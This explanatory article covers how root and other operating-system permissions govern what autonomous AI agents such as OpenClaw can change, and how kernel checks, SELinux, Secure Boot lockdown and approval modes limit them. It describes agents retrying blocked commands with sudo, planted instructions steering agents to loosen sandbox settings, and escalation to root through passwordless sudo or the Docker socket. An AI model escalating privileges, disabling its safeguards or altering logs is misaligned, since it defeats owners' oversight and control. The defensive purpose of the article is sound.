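# Root-level access in autonomous AI agents: how broad operating-system permissions let software alter critical files and run commands

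## What is root access, and what does it mean for an AI agent to have it?

Root is the administrator account on Unix-like operating systems such as Linux and macOS. A program running as root can read, alter or delete nearly any file on the machine, stop other programs, and turn off protections that restrict other accounts. System administrators have used the account for decades, mostly to install software and make repairs. More recently, some AI agents have also run as root. In these agents, a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, with little or no human input between steps. An agent with root access can rewrite the files a computer needs to start, then erase the record of having done so. The agent's permissions determine whether the machine would block such actions, regardless of whether the model would ever attempt them.

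### Accounts, files and the kernel

The kernel is the core program of an operating system and controls the hardware. Other programs can reach the disk or the network only through requests to the kernel, which grants or refuses each one. A running program is called a process, and every process runs under a user account, which Unix-like systems identify by a number. A new process normally inherits this number from the process that started it, so when user 1000 opens a text editor, the editor also runs as user 1000.

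Each file also belongs to one account and one group of accounts, and its permissions set who may read it, write to it, or run it as a program. Before a process can open a file, the kernel checks the process's identity against those permissions. A person's letters and photographs belong to that person's account. The list of accounts, the programs that start with the machine, and most of the system's logs belong to root, and an ordinary process that tries to change them gets an error, usually "permission denied".

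Root is user number 0, and any account with that number has the same powers, whatever its name. According to the Linux manual page *capabilities(7)*, processes with that number on traditional Unix systems "bypass all kernel permission checks". Linux developers have since divided this exemption into separate units called capabilities (the term is unrelated to what an AI model can do). One capability lets a process ignore the read and write permissions on files, and another lets it change any file's owner. Others let it reconfigure the firewall, load new code into the kernel, read and write the memory of other processes, and turn off the kernel's auditing. A process running as root ordinarily has all of them.

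The division is meant to limit damage. An attacker who takes over a program with only one or two capabilities can do less than if the program were running as root. In practice, the division is less clean, because one capability, CAP_SYS_ADMIN, has accumulated so many unrelated powers that *capabilities(7)* calls it "the new root" and asks kernel developers not to make the problem worse.

Few administrators work as root all day, since one mistyped command can wreck a system. Instead, they use su or sudo when they need root's powers. According to the manual page *su(1)*, su runs commands under another account, or opens a root shell if the user names no account. It normally asks for the root password. Debian's *SUDO(8)* describes sudo as a way to run a command as root or another user, if the machine's security policy permits it. Sudo usually asks for the person's own password, and it logs who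 ran which command. On macOS and Ubuntu, the first account created can use sudo from the start. An administrator can also configure sudo to skip the password, and then any process under that account can run a command as root by putting "sudo" in front of it.

On Windows, the Administrator account and other accounts with the same rights can change settings for the whole machine. Since Windows Vista, though, a program that such a user starts generally runs without those rights until someone approves a prompt. The operating system's own services run under another account, SYSTEM, also called LocalSystem. Windows privileges can override the permissions on a particular file or other object, and LocalSystem has almost all of these privileges, according to Microsoft's *User Rights*, a guide from the Windows 2000 period. LocalSystem also acts as the computer on the network and presents the computer's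 credentials, its proofs of identity, to remote servers, according to Microsoft's *LocalSystem Account*.

Microsoft adds that most services do not need such a high level of privilege. The same page has a warning that also applies to agents, because a process's permissions do not depend on why it was started. If a SYSTEM service opens a command window to run a prepared list of commands, a user at the keyboard can press Ctrl+C to end the list and keep the window, with SYSTEM's permissions.

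### What the agent adds

A language model on its own only takes in text and produces text. An ordinary program called the agent runtime connects it to tools. The model outputs a tool call, which is a structured request such as "run this command" or "write this text to that file", and the runtime reads the call, runs the tool and returns the result to the model. The shell, a program that accepts typed commands and starts other programs, is among the most powerful tools a runtime can offer, because an administrator can do nearly everything from it.

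The owner of a laptop with a full disk might start an agent and type "free up some space". The runtime passes this sentence to the model, along with a description of the available tools. The model responds with a tool call to measure the size of each folder. The runtime passes the command to the shell, which starts a process to run it, and the results go back to the model as text. They might show 40 gigabytes of old video exports in the owner's home folder and 12 gigabytes of system logs. The model then issues a command to delete the videos, which succeeds because the process runs as the laptop's owner, who also owns those files. When the model issues a command to delete the logs, the kernel blocks it because they belong to root. The model receives the error message as text and may well issue the same command again with sudo in front.

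Whether that second attempt succeeds depends on the sudo policy and on whether the runtime requires the owner's approval first, not on how clever the model is or how good its reasons are. The account that matters is the one on the machine where the commands run, even if the model runs in a data centre elsewhere. Strictly speaking, an agent has root when the processes its runtime starts run as user 0, or can become user 0 without anyone's approval.

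### Three things that people call root access

People who talk about agents usually use "root access" loosely. The term can mean literal root on a machine, as in the Linux manual, but it often means the full authority of the person who started the agent, and sometimes administrator rights in a cloud or identity system. An agent can have any one of these without the others.

An agent that someone starts from their own account gets that person's full permissions, unless something restricts them, but not root access. The kernel still checks each request, and the agent cannot replace system files or load code into the kernel. But it can access whatever belongs to the person, including documents, mail, the browser's saved logins, and the keys and tokens that open other systems. On a desktop computer, the kernel mostly doesn't distinguish a person's spreadsheet program from their agent, since both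 run under the same user ID. For many people, losing their own data would be worse than losing the operating system, which anyone can reinstall in an afternoon. The loss of the 40 gigabytes of video did not involve root access.

Administrator rights in a cloud or identity system are separate from root access on a machine. An organisation may rent its servers from a provider, or keep all its staff accounts in one central service, and the provider's software checks a credential and looks up what the holder may do. An administrator may do nearly anything, including creating and deleting servers, databases and backups, and giving other accounts access or taking it away. Amazon Web Services confusingly calls the identity that owns an account its "root user", although no user number 0 is involved. An agent can hold administrator rights while running under an account with few privileges on a laptop,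 if a file in that account contains the right key. Any damage it did with that key would be to machines where it had never run.

Meredith Whittaker, the president of the encrypted messaging service Signal, has given the most prominent warning about agents and root access, and she is mainly concerned with access to a person's data. At the SXSW festival she compared using agents to "putting your brain in a jar", according to TechRadar's *Agentic AI has “profound” issues with security and privacy, Signal President says*. In a July 2025 conversation in Geneva, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Delegated decisions, amplified risks* (2025), she said that to book a restaurant and tell one's friends, an agent needs the calendar, a credit card, the browser, the contact list and the messages, and therefore "kind of Unix root level access across your system". She described root as "the master key to your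 house", but added that she was using the term colloquially and that not all agentic systems technically have root.

Whittaker was right to add that, because nothing on her list requires root access. On many desktop computers, an agent with a user's ordinary permissions could reach that user's calendar, card, browser, contacts and messages. Phones separate apps from one another more strictly, and there she objects to companies building agents into the operating system itself, with permissions that extend into other firms' apps. *Signal's president warns AI agents are an existential threat* (Nolan, 2025) quotes her calling this "a very, very dangerous architectural decision". By June 2026 she was calling agents such as Copilot a "backdoor", again because they require access to messages, calendars and credit cards, according to *Signal's Meredith Whittaker says AI chatbots 'are not your friends'*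 (Constantin, 2026).

Signal's response fits this reading. In Geneva, Whittaker had asked for a way for developers to block agents from their apps. Klosowski (2026) reported in *Signal Moves to Block AI Agents* that in November 2026 Signal announced an update to its iPhone and Android apps that tries to keep agents out of private chats and is on by default. A barrier inside an app can help against an agent that works through the operating system's normal permissions. It would help much less against literal root, because a process with root's full powers on Linux can read the memory of any other process, including a messaging app.

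Business writing uses the term even more broadly. *The 'Root Permissions' Problem*, a post on the RSA Conference's website by Karpovich, a marketing specialist at the firm Brightside AI, defines root permission as complete control of a system. It attributes to Whittaker the remark that agents are "like giving AI root permissions to all the relevant databases". Its own example is a customer-service agent with access to an organisation's billing, product, shipping and support databases. This is closest to administrator rights in a cloud or identity system, because the access spans the organisation's services rather than one machine, but an agent can read all four databases without having administrator rights.

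### Least privilege, and why an agent strains it

Security engineers have had a rule for such cases since the early 1970s, called the principle of least privilege. A program gets only the permissions its task needs, and only for as long as it needs them. The usual citation is Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, which says that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job".

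Jerome Saltzer described the principle of least privilege two years before the tutorial, in a 1973 internal memo titled *The "Principle of Least Privilege" and Multics*. He worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on Multics, an early system that let many people share one computer, and he credited the principle to David J. Edwards of the US National Security Agency. One of the memo's first examples was the Multics command processor, the counterpart of today's shell. Its designers had placed it outside the supervisor, roughly the kernel, because it did not need the supervisor's privileges. Saltzer's longer 1974 account, *Protection and Control of Information Sharing in Multics*, gave reasons for the principle. Accidents do less harm when programs hold fewer privileges, and there are fewer programs to inspect when someone asks whether a privilege has been misused. *The Protection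 of Information in Computer Systems* grew out of that article, according to *Security Design Principles* (2012).

Multics also gave each process an unforgeable identifier, which in the simplest case was the name of the person responsible for its actions. Saltzer and Schroeder call the holder of such an identity a principal, and define it as "the unit of accountability in a computer system". An agent that runs under its owner's account fits this definition poorly, because the logs will show the owner's name beside commands that the owner neither typed nor saw.

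Least privilege is workable for conventional programs, though tedious. A nightly backup program, for example, reads the folders on a list and writes to one disk. Its developers settled that when they wrote the code, so an administrator can grant those rights and withhold others, such as the right to install software. Administrators rarely reach the true minimum even here, and in practice remove only the permissions that are plainly unnecessary. Still, they know roughly what the program will do tomorrow, because it did the same thing last night.

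An administrator learns much less from reading an agent runtime's code. The code runs whatever tool calls the model returns, within whatever limits somebody has set. Which files those calls touch depends on the request, the contents of the disk, and any text the agent reads along the way, including text someone has planted to mislead it. The owner of the full laptop could not have listed the folders to empty beforehand, because finding them was the agent's task.

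The principle of least privilege limits a program to the access its task needs. This is hard to apply to an agent because nobody knows what access it needs until the task is over, so whoever sets it up is tempted to grant enough for the worst case. Karpovich argues instead that agents break least privilege because they need access across departments. That seems mistaken, because an agent whose task needs four databases can have access to all four without violating the principle.

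As of 1973, Saltzer had found no example of a serious conflict between least privilege and what a system was supposed to do, and he thought most violations came from short-term programming convenience. An agent told to "fix whatever is wrong with this server" seems to present a real conflict, though probably only a partial one. On the laptop, measuring the folders required broad permission to look, but deleting required permission in only a few places, which the owner could have granted after the measuring was done. People who use sudo get root permission in much the same way, one command at a time. Human administrators also decide what to do as they go along, and organisations have given them root for half a century. But organisations choose their administrators and have watched them work, and administrators type commands slowly.

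## How does a model's output become a change to a critical file?

Suppose the owner of a small office server asks an agent to let colleagues reach a test website that runs on it. The server's firewall, which accepts or rejects network connections, is blocking them, so the agent tries to add a line to the firewall's rules file. An agent runtime, a shell and an editing program each pass the model's request along, and then the kernel allows or refuses the change. The kernel receives a file name, an operation and an account number, but not the owner's original request.

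### From the model's text to the kernel

The model starts the process with a tool call. Anthropic's *Bash tool*, which documents how Claude models request shell commands, gives an example in which a user asks for a list of Python files. The model returns a short structured block containing the tool's name, an identifier and the command `ls *.py`. Nothing on the server has changed at this point because, in Anthropic's words, "Claude doesn't run commands itself".

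The runtime takes the command out of the block and sends it to a shell. In Anthropic's sample code, the runtime keeps one shell open, so if the agent changes folders or settings, the change carries over to the next command. The developer supplies the shell, the time limits and any checks on commands. Anthropic calls its own sample check "a tripwire for obvious mistakes, not an enforcement boundary". OpenAI's *Shell* describes the same division of work. The model issues a `shell_call`, and the developer's runtime executes it and sends back a `shell_call_output`. OpenAI will also run the commands on its own machines if the developer prefers.

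To run a program, the shell typically makes a copy of itself, and the copy then replaces itself with the new program. Both steps normally preserve the user's identity, according to the Linux man-pages *credentials(7)* and *EXECVE(2)*. If the server's owner is user 1000 and started the runtime, then the runtime, the shell and the editing program all run as user 1000. The agent therefore gets the owner's permissions by default, unless someone deliberately withholds them.

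A process has more than one user ID. The real ID records who owns the process, and the effective ID determines what it may do. For file access, Linux checks a separate filesystem ID, which is nearly always the same as the effective ID. The real and effective IDs usually match, but when someone runs a program file that has the set-user-ID bit, the kernel normally sets the process's effective ID to the file owner's ID.

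This is how sudo works. Its file belongs to root, so it starts with root's powers no matter who launches it, then applies the sudo policy before running anything else. The shell session in Anthropic's sample can't handle password prompts, so an agent using it would ordinarily get stuck unless the owner has set sudo not to ask for a password.

Once it is running, the editing program makes a system call, which is a process's request to the kernel. It gives the path of the rules file and asks to open the file for writing. The kernel compares the user and group numbers of the process that made the call with the file's owner, group and permissions. If the check succeeds, the program gets a handle to the open file and writes the new rule. If it fails, the kernel returns an error code and the file stays unchanged. The program turns the code into the "permission denied" message that the model receives.

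The permission check applies to whichever process makes the system call, which sometimes surprises even experienced administrators. When a user redirects a command's output into a file, the shell opens that file before the command starts. Putting sudo in front of the command therefore doesn't help, because the command would run as root but the shell still runs as user 1000.

### An account number and no intention

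The kernel would handle the write the same way if the owner had typed the command by hand, if the model had misunderstood the request, or if the agent had read a web page with an instruction planted in it. In each case, a process belonging to user 1000 makes a system call to write to the same file. The kernel treats the runtime like any other process, and the system call does not include the sentence about colleagues and a test website.

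Security researchers call this distance between low-level operations and their meaning the semantic gap. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) argue in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that the gap is a particular problem for agents, because a model can go straight from a request in ordinary language to a tool call, with no stable layer between them where someone could enforce a rule. In one of their examples, a user tells an agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a service where programmers keep code and track tasks. A proper rule would let the agent open that issue and write in its comment box, but do nothing else in the user's GitLab session.

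User numbers and file permissions can't express that rule. Whether the agent posts a comment or deletes the whole project, the kernel handles a process run by user 1000 that sends data over a network connection.

The same limitation makes the kernel's check dependable. A model trained never to touch the firewall will probably leave it alone, but the probability depends on what it has read. As Christodorescu and colleagues point out, a check that refuses 99% of forbidden requests still allows 1%, which an attacker can exploit. The kernel compares numbers, so no wording in the model's output can change the result. It can enforce only crude rules, but barring kernel bugs, it enforces them every time.

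### Working through mode 0644

Suppose the firewall's rules file belongs to user 0 and group 0 and has mode 0644, a common setting for configuration files that anyone may read but only root should change. The mode encodes the file's permissions. Its leading zero means that the set-user-ID bit and two related bits are off. The other three digits set the permissions for the file's owner, members of its group, and everyone else, in that order.

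Each digit is the sum of the permissions it grants, with 4 for reading, 2 for writing and 1 for running the file as a program. The 6 is 4 + 2, so the owner may read and write. Each 4 allows reading only. In binary, the digits are 110, 100 and 100. These are the three groups of three bits that the Linux man-pages' *path_resolution(7)* describes.

The kernel first checks each folder along the path in order, and refuses the request at the first one the process lacks permission to search. It then applies only one of the file's three digits. If the process's user number matches the owner's, the kernel uses the first digit. Otherwise, it uses the second if any of the process's groups matches the file's group, and the third if none does.

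The editing program runs as user 1000 and doesn't belong to group 0, so it is neither the file's owner nor in the file's group, and the last permission digit applies. That digit is 4, or 100 in binary. Writing requires the middle bit to be 1, but here it is 0, so the kernel refuses the request. If the same program runs as user 0, it is the owner, and the owner's digit applies. That digit is 6, or 110 in binary, and its middle bit is 1, so the write succeeds.

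| Process | Digit that applies | Request | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| User 1000, not in group 0 | Third: 4 (100) | Read | Allowed |
| User 1000, not in group 0 | Third: 4 (100) | Write | Refused |
| User 1000, in group 0 | Second: 4 (100) | Write | Refused |
| User 0 | First: 6 (110) | Write | Allowed |

If an administrator had set the file's mode to 0666, every account that could reach the file could rewrite it, and the agent would not need root. The folder's permissions matter too, because deleting or replacing a file normally depends on write permission for the folder that contains it. If user 1000 could write to that folder, an agent running as user 1000 could usually move root's file aside and put its own in the same place. This is why system folders normally belong to root.

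The new line opens the firewall only once the firewall loads it, which usually happens when the machine starts or an administrator tells the firewall to reload its rules. Changing the rules in force requires a separate privilege, which root has, so root would succeed at this step and user 1000 would fail here too. Root could also change the rules in force without editing the file, but a restart would normally bring the old rules back.

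### The capability that exempts root

In this example, root passed the check as the file's owner. Its exemption matters when the mode digits don't grant access. Suppose an administrator changes the mode to 0444, which gives nobody permission to write. User 0 still owns the file, but the owner's digit is now 4, whose middle bit is zero. Without the exemption, the kernel would refuse root as it refused user 1000.

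Root can write to the file anyway because its processes normally have a capability called CAP_DAC_OVERRIDE. DAC stands for discretionary access control, the usual system in which a file's owner decides who may use it. According to the Linux man-pages, the capability overrides all of these permission checks, except that a process can run a file as a program only if at least one of the file's three execute bits is set. Root therefore can't run the rules file as a program while its mode is 0644, but it can change the mode first.

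A narrower capability, CAP_DAC_READ_SEARCH, lets a process read every file and search every folder without granting write access to any of them. A nightly backup program needs little more than that.

What an agent can do to a machine depends on both its user number and its capabilities. User number 0 and the capabilities usually come together, but an administrator can start a process as user 0 and strip it of every capability. That process can still write to a root-owned file with mode 0644, because the owner's digit allows it, and user 0 owns most of the system's files. A process that runs as user 1000 can write to the same file without owning it if it has CAP_DAC_OVERRIDE.

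The kernel also keeps several sets of capabilities for each process. Its permission checks use the effective set, while the permitted set limits which capabilities the process may use. According to *capabilities(7)*, a process that drops a capability from its permitted set can regain it only by running a set-user-ID program that belongs to root, such as sudo, or a program file with that capability attached. The bounding set limits what a process can gain this way. Dropping privileges inside an agent's process therefore does little good if the agent can still run sudo without a password.

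Some capabilities are close to root on their own. CAP_DAC_OVERRIDE lets a process rewrite the list of accounts, CAP_SETUID lets it take any user number, including 0, and CAP_SYS_MODULE lets it load code into the kernel. An administrator who gives an agent CAP_DAC_OVERRIDE so that it can edit a few configuration files has, in practice, given it nearly full root access.

### What root can change

Under ordinary Linux permissions, broken software that runs as root controls the whole file system, as Oracle warns in its guidance for administrators. An agent that has misread its instructions is broken software in this sense. On a Linux machine with no further protections, root gives it access to the following:

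| What root can change | Consequence | How hard it is to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts and passwords | A new account, or new rights for an old one, lets someone in later. A changed password can lock out the real administrator. | A reset takes minutes. Making sure that no extra account or login key remains takes much longer. |
| Programs started at boot | An altered program runs again after every restart, often as root. A damaged one can stop the machine from starting. | An administrator can restore the files from a clean copy, but may need to start the machine from other media. |
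| Security software | Malware scanners and monitoring tools stop, or skip whatever their new settings exclude. | Restarting them is quick. Nobody can recover what they failed to record in the meantime. |
| Firewall and network settings | Private services become reachable from outside, traffic takes another route, or the machine drops off the network. | The old settings are easy to restore if a copy exists. Data that has already left is gone. |
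| Logs | Entries disappear or change, auditing stops, or a wrong clock makes the recorded times useless. | Impossible without a copy on another machine. |
| The kernel | An altered kernel can hide files and processes from every program on the machine, including the tools for finding them. | The safe course is to rebuild the machine from trusted media. |
| Other users' data | Anyone's files can be read, altered or deleted, as can the memory of running programs. | Backups can restore deleted files. Nothing can recall copies. |

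Windows keeps many of these settings elsewhere, notably in the registry, its central configuration database, but an agent running under the SYSTEM account can do most of the same damage.

How hard a change is to undo depends less on its size than on whether anyone can find out what was changed. A wrong firewall rule takes one line to correct. But a process that has run as root could also have changed the logs and the kernel, so no check run on that machine can prove that it changed only the rule. This is why administrators often rebuild a machine after an intruder has had root access.

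An administrator doesn't need to rebuild the machine after every mistake by an agent. If the runtime kept a complete record of the agent's commands somewhere the agent couldn't reach, the administrator can use it to reverse the changes one by one. But if the agent may have followed planted instructions and the only record is on the machine itself, that record may have been altered, and the administrator is in much the same position as after a break-in.

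### What an agent can do without root

Many agents never run as root and can still do serious harm. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, examined agents that people install on their own computers, such as OpenClaw and Nanobot. These run "with the full privileges of the user who launches them". For an agent running as user 1000, the kernel's check succeeds on nearly everything that user 1000 owns:

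- Documents, photographs and stored mail. If a folder synchronises with a cloud service, a deletion can spread to the owner's other devices.
- Private keys, which are files that log the user in to other machines without a password. If one of them opens the root account on a server, an agent with no special rights on the laptop can become root on that server.
- Tokens, the strings that programs store so that they don't have to ask the user to log in to an online service again. A token may allow as much as the user's password does, and some remain valid for months.
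- Browser sessions. A website recognises a logged-in user by a small piece of data that the browser stores. A program that copies it can often act as that user without the password or the second login code, although some browsers and websites make this harder.

The agent can also interfere with the owner's other programs. The kernel uses user numbers to determine which processes may signal each other, including to stop, so a process running as user 1000 can generally stop the same user's backup program. The agent can also edit the files that run whenever the owner logs in or opens a shell. A mistake or planted command in those files will take effect each time they run, even without root access.

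If the owner is also an administrator, those files weaken the separation between the two accounts, because the owner will eventually type a password into sudo in a shell whose start-up file the agent could have changed. The 0644 example is accurate, but on a personal computer those permissions give less protection than they appear to.

A command can do serious damage without root, depending on which files it can reach. In OpenAI's hosted shell, commands run without sudo in a container (an isolated environment for running programs) that has no outgoing network access by default, and OpenAI deletes the container's data when it expires. A command that deleted every file within reach would destroy a temporary workspace there, but in a local shell on the owner's laptop, it could destroy years of documents, even without root.

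Several of the eleven attacks on agents that Christodorescu and colleagues collect also involve data theft, including secrets leaked from the coding agent Devin. Root access matters most on shared machines, where it exposes every other user's files, and on machines whose logs an investigator will later need, because root can alter those logs.

### What root cannot override

In 2020, the Linux developer Matthew Garrett wrote on his blog, mjg59, "Root is a user - a privileged user, but nevertheless a user." A process running as root still has to go through the kernel to reach anything outside its own memory. Root is exempt from file permissions, but that may not be enough if the kernel applies a further rule or if the thing to protect is on another machine.

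#### Mandatory access rules

Security-Enhanced Linux (SELinux) adds its own check to the ordinary permissions. It is a form of mandatory access control, in which an administrator sets a policy for the whole machine and a file's owner can't waive it. Every process and file has a label, and the policy lists what a process may do to a file or another process based on their labels. Anything the policy doesn't list is forbidden.

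In an example from Red Hat's *Getting started with SELinux*, the policy lets a web server read the website's folder but has no rule for the machine's temporary folder, so an attacker who takes over the server still can't get into the temporary folder. The kernel applies SELinux only after the ordinary permissions have allowed a request, so the policy can add restrictions but can't override a refusal.

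This can stop root. Packt's *SELinux System Administration* shows root, which is user number 0, getting "Permission denied" when it tries to read the file where Linux keeps its scrambled passwords, and again when it tries to change the file's permissions. In the firewall example, a write by user 0 would pass the 0644 check but fail if the policy did not let a process with that label alter firewall rules.

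On most machines, though, SELinux would not have stopped the agent. On Red Hat Enterprise Linux, all users, including root, are "unconfined" by default, meaning SELinux places only minimal restrictions on them, according to Red Hat's *Managing confined and unconfined users*. A program inherits the SELinux restrictions of the user who starts it, unless the policy has a special rule for that program, so an agent started by an unconfined administrator will usually be unconfined too. Root can also switch SELinux to permissive mode, which logs forbidden actions without blocking them.

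Administrators can set tighter limits with extra configuration. Red Hat supplies confined roles for separate tasks, such as managing databases, logs or the audit system. SELinux also keeps its own user identity for each login, which doesn't change when a person uses sudo, so a process can become user 0 and still be under the restrictions of the account that started it. But by default, the general system administrator's role includes all the others, including control of the SELinux policy, so an agent with that role could rewrite the rules meant to confine it.

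#### Signed boot

With signed boot, called Secure Boot on most PCs, the computer checks a digital signature on each piece of software it loads, up to and including the kernel. If root replaces the kernel on the disk with an altered one, the signature no longer matches and the computer does not start it.

For years this protected less than it seemed to, because root could alter the kernel in memory without changing the file on disk. Root could then install an ordinary program that made the same change at every boot. Garrett spent seven years on lockdown, a feature that blocks these methods, and Linux adopted it in version 5.4.

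Under lockdown, even root can load only kernel modules with a valid signature, and can't write directly to the kernel's memory or switch to an unsigned kernel without a restart. Linux can also accept a file that its separate integrity-checking system has verified. According to the Linux man-pages' *kernel_lockdown(7)*, lockdown turns on automatically when a PC starts in Secure Boot mode. Root can't simply turn it off. A reader of the blog mjg59 who tried got the error "Operation not permitted". Another reader turned lockdown on by hand and found it off after a restart, so it is much stronger when Secure Boot enables it every time.

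Lockdown has a stricter mode that also stops root from reading secrets in the kernel's memory. Garrett advised general-purpose Linux distributions against it. The kernel has no good way to mark which parts of its memory contain secrets, so the mode has to block access to all of it, and developers lose legitimate tools for diagnosing faults.

Lockdown leaves most rows of the table unchanged. Root can still change accounts, firewall rules and the programs that start after the kernel, and can delete the kernel, leaving the machine unable to start. One of Garrett's readers asked what use an untouched kernel is if the shell is compromised. It is useful because the kernel enforces the other restrictions. If root could alter the kernel, a confined SELinux role would provide very little protection, because root could remove the code that applies the policy. Lockdown is much more useful when combined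 with rules that also restrict root than it is alone.

#### Read-only storage and logs kept elsewhere

Software can mark a disk as read-only, or mark a single file as immutable so that even root can't write to it. Root can remove either mark, so they offer little protection against an agent that is trying to work around obstacles. They still help against careless mistakes, because the first attempt to write fails and the error may make the agent or its owner stop.

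Files are much better protected when something outside the machine makes their storage read-only, such as a physical write-protect switch on a drive or a host computer that blocks changes to a virtual disk. Root inside the machine can't alter those files. It can attach other storage at the same place in the folder tree, and programs that ask for the old path will then get the new files. The originals are still intact, though, and a restart normally brings them back if the start-up settings are also on the protected disk.

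Logs are safest when they are sent to another machine as each event happens. A process with root access on the first machine can then stop sending logs or send false ones, but it can't change the entries that have already arrived. If a busy server suddenly stops sending logs, that is a reason to investigate.

The runtime's records also need protection from the agent. Anthropic advises developers to record each command before it runs and its output after it finishes, so that a command leaves a trace even if it hangs or breaks the session. If the runtime saves those records in a file under the agent's account, the agent can edit them without root access. Sending them to another machine prevents this only if the agent can't log in there, and administrators often keep the keys to their log servers on the machines those servers monitor.

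## How do agents come to hold more access than their task needs?

Agents mostly accumulate excess access through defaults and shortcuts that seemed reasonable at the time. Often, someone installs an agent under whichever account is open, turns off a password prompt that keeps interrupting it, and never revisits either choice. The agent may then be able to change firewall rules, even though few owners deliberately decide to allow this. An administrator can find much of this excess access with ordinary commands.

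Most of the routes to excess access exist in OpenClaw, a self-hosted agent that spread quickly in early 2026. People run it on a personal computer or a rented server, where a long-running program called the Gateway connects chat services such as Telegram and WhatsApp to a language model. The owner can then text the agent from a phone to have it run commands on that machine. By June 2026, OpenClaw had more than 377,000 stars, a kind of public bookmark, on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to the unofficial guide *Security Overview*.

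### What OpenClaw may do by default

By default, OpenClaw can run any shell command with its owner's permissions, read and write the owner's files, control a web browser and send messages through connected services. The developers confirm in OpenClaw's *The trust boundary* that sandboxing is off by default and that commands run on the Gateway's machine without prompts. They describe the default product as a personal assistant for one trusted operator. In the July 2026 version of OpenClaw's *Security*, they called the absence of prompts "intentional UX, not a vulnerability by itself".

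The defaults are much stricter about who can give the agent instructions. On an ordinary installation, the Gateway accepts connections only from its own machine, and most chat channels send strangers a pairing code instead of processing their messages, according to the October version of OpenClaw's *Security*. If the owner lets several people instruct the agent, though, they all share its permissions.

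One group of settings controls where commands run. The sandbox can be off, on for every session except the owner's main chat, or on for all sessions. When it is on, commands run by default under a non-root account in a Docker container that has no network access, no Linux capabilities and read-only system files. Installing software there requires network access, writable system files and root, so an owner who wants the agent to do it has to undo three of these protections, according to OpenClaw's *Sandboxing*. The Gateway stays outside the sandbox.

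Another group controls whether a command runs on the host, meaning the machine itself and not the sandbox. OpenClaw's *Permission modes* lists five choices:

| Mode | What happens to a command on the host |
|---|---|
| `deny` | The runtime blocks it. |
| `allowlist` | It runs if it is on a list of approved commands. Otherwise the runtime refuses it without asking. |
| `ask` | It runs if it is on the list. Otherwise the runtime asks a person. |
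| `auto` | It runs if it is on the list. Otherwise an automatic reviewer allows it once, refuses it or asks a person. |
| `full` | It runs without an ordinary prompt. |

The default is `full`, but it used to be stricter. An earlier code change, *fix: default exec security to allowlist*, limited host commands to an approved list unless the owner chose otherwise, and at that time commands went to the sandbox by default. In version 2026.4.2, the developers let commands run without prompts by default, which the release notes, *npm openclaw 2026.4.2*, call "YOLO mode". They later added `auto` and conceded in OpenClaw's *Safer Than YOLO* that skipping prompts was "too blunt as the only good answer for everyday use". They kept `full` as the default but may reconsider if `auto` proves useful.

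The developers have tightened some other settings. Before version 2026.4.20, if a model had access to the owner's configuration tool, planted text could lead it to change the sandbox policy, enable plugins or alter the Gateway's login settings, according to OSV's *GHSA-7jm2-g593-4qrc*, an entry in a public database of software flaws. That tool can no longer write configuration. The agent can still request changes through a separate tool, and under the default full access, OpenClaw makes permitted changes without asking anyone, according to OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions*.

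An upgrade can also widen access. OpenClaw now lets an agent chatting on one service send messages on another by default, and upgrading turns this on for any installation whose owner never set the option. Administrators therefore need to recheck the settings after each upgrade. The command `openclaw sandbox explain` shows where commands will run, and `openclaw security audit` lists risky settings.

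### The account, sudo and the container service

Agents often get excess access from the account that launches them. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) reports that OpenClaw, running under its user's account, can access even its own program files, so an attacker who hijacks a session could in theory disable the agent's security features.

An agent can easily end up running as root. A Linux system service runs as root unless its configuration names another account, and a program in a Docker container normally does too unless someone has chosen a different account. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) cites OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, whose assessments found that newly deployed agents often have elevated processes and exposed management ports. An administrator can use `ps` to see which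 account the agent runtime and each program it has started are running under.

An account can look ordinary in that list and still be able to become root through sudo. Many ready-made cloud server images let their first account use sudo without a password, so an agent installed there may have root access from the start. This is convenient for installing system updates overnight, but *Lessons from Penetration Tests* points out that a hijacked session can use the same access to change passwords and keep control of the machine.

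To check whether an agent's account can use sudo without a password, an administrator can run `sudo -l -U` followed by the account's name and look for entries marked NOPASSWD. An entry for a single command also needs attention, because text editors and package managers can usually start other programs, which then run as root too.

An agent can also get root access through a container service such as Docker, which is easier to miss. Docker normally runs a background service as root, and other programs send it requests through a file called a socket. Anyone who can use the socket can have the service start a container with the host's disk attached, then change the host's files as root. The sudo log doesn't record these changes because they don't involve sudo. On many Linux machines, any member of the `docker` group can use the socket. Developers often join the group to avoid typing sudo before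 every Docker command, and an agent running under their account gets the same access.

Turning on OpenClaw's sandbox to restrict some commands can give others more access. The sandbox uses Docker by default, so the Gateway's account needs access to the Docker socket. OpenClaw stops owners from attaching the socket to a sandbox, so commands inside cannot reach it. But if the owner sandboxes everything except the main chat, commands from that chat still run on the host under an account that can control Docker. Unless the administrator has set up a container service that runs without root, the main chat may gain a way to become root.

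Running `id` with the account's name shows whether the account belongs to the `docker` group. An administrator should also check the Docker socket's permissions and look for containers that have the socket attached, because a program inside one can control the host in the same way.

### When the approval prompts are off

OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* explains that once someone approves a command, it can change whatever the file permissions allow, so an approval prompt doesn't reduce what an account can do. Without prompts, the account's permissions may be the only limit, so combining an account that has broad permissions with a no-prompt setting is much worse than either alone.

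Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a different default from OpenClaw, which is a general assistant that many people also use for programming. In Claude Code's Manual mode, which the settings file calls `default`, the agent stops before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. Both products offer less restrictive and more restrictive settings:

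| | OpenClaw | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Shell command under the default settings | Runs on the host without a prompt | Waits for the user's approval in most cases |
| Automatic review | `auto`: a reviewer handles commands that are not on the approved list | Auto mode: a second model reviews actions instead of the user |
| Setting that skips prompts | `full`, the default | `bypassPermissions`, which someone has to choose |

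Rules that forbid particular tools still apply even in `bypassPermissions` mode, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*. Similarly, according to Docker's *Permissions*, Docker's agent first checks whether an action is forbidden, then whether it is permitted. It leaves any other action to the session's safety mode, whose decision depends partly on whether the runtime has labelled the action safe. Listing a folder's contents, for example, counts as safe.

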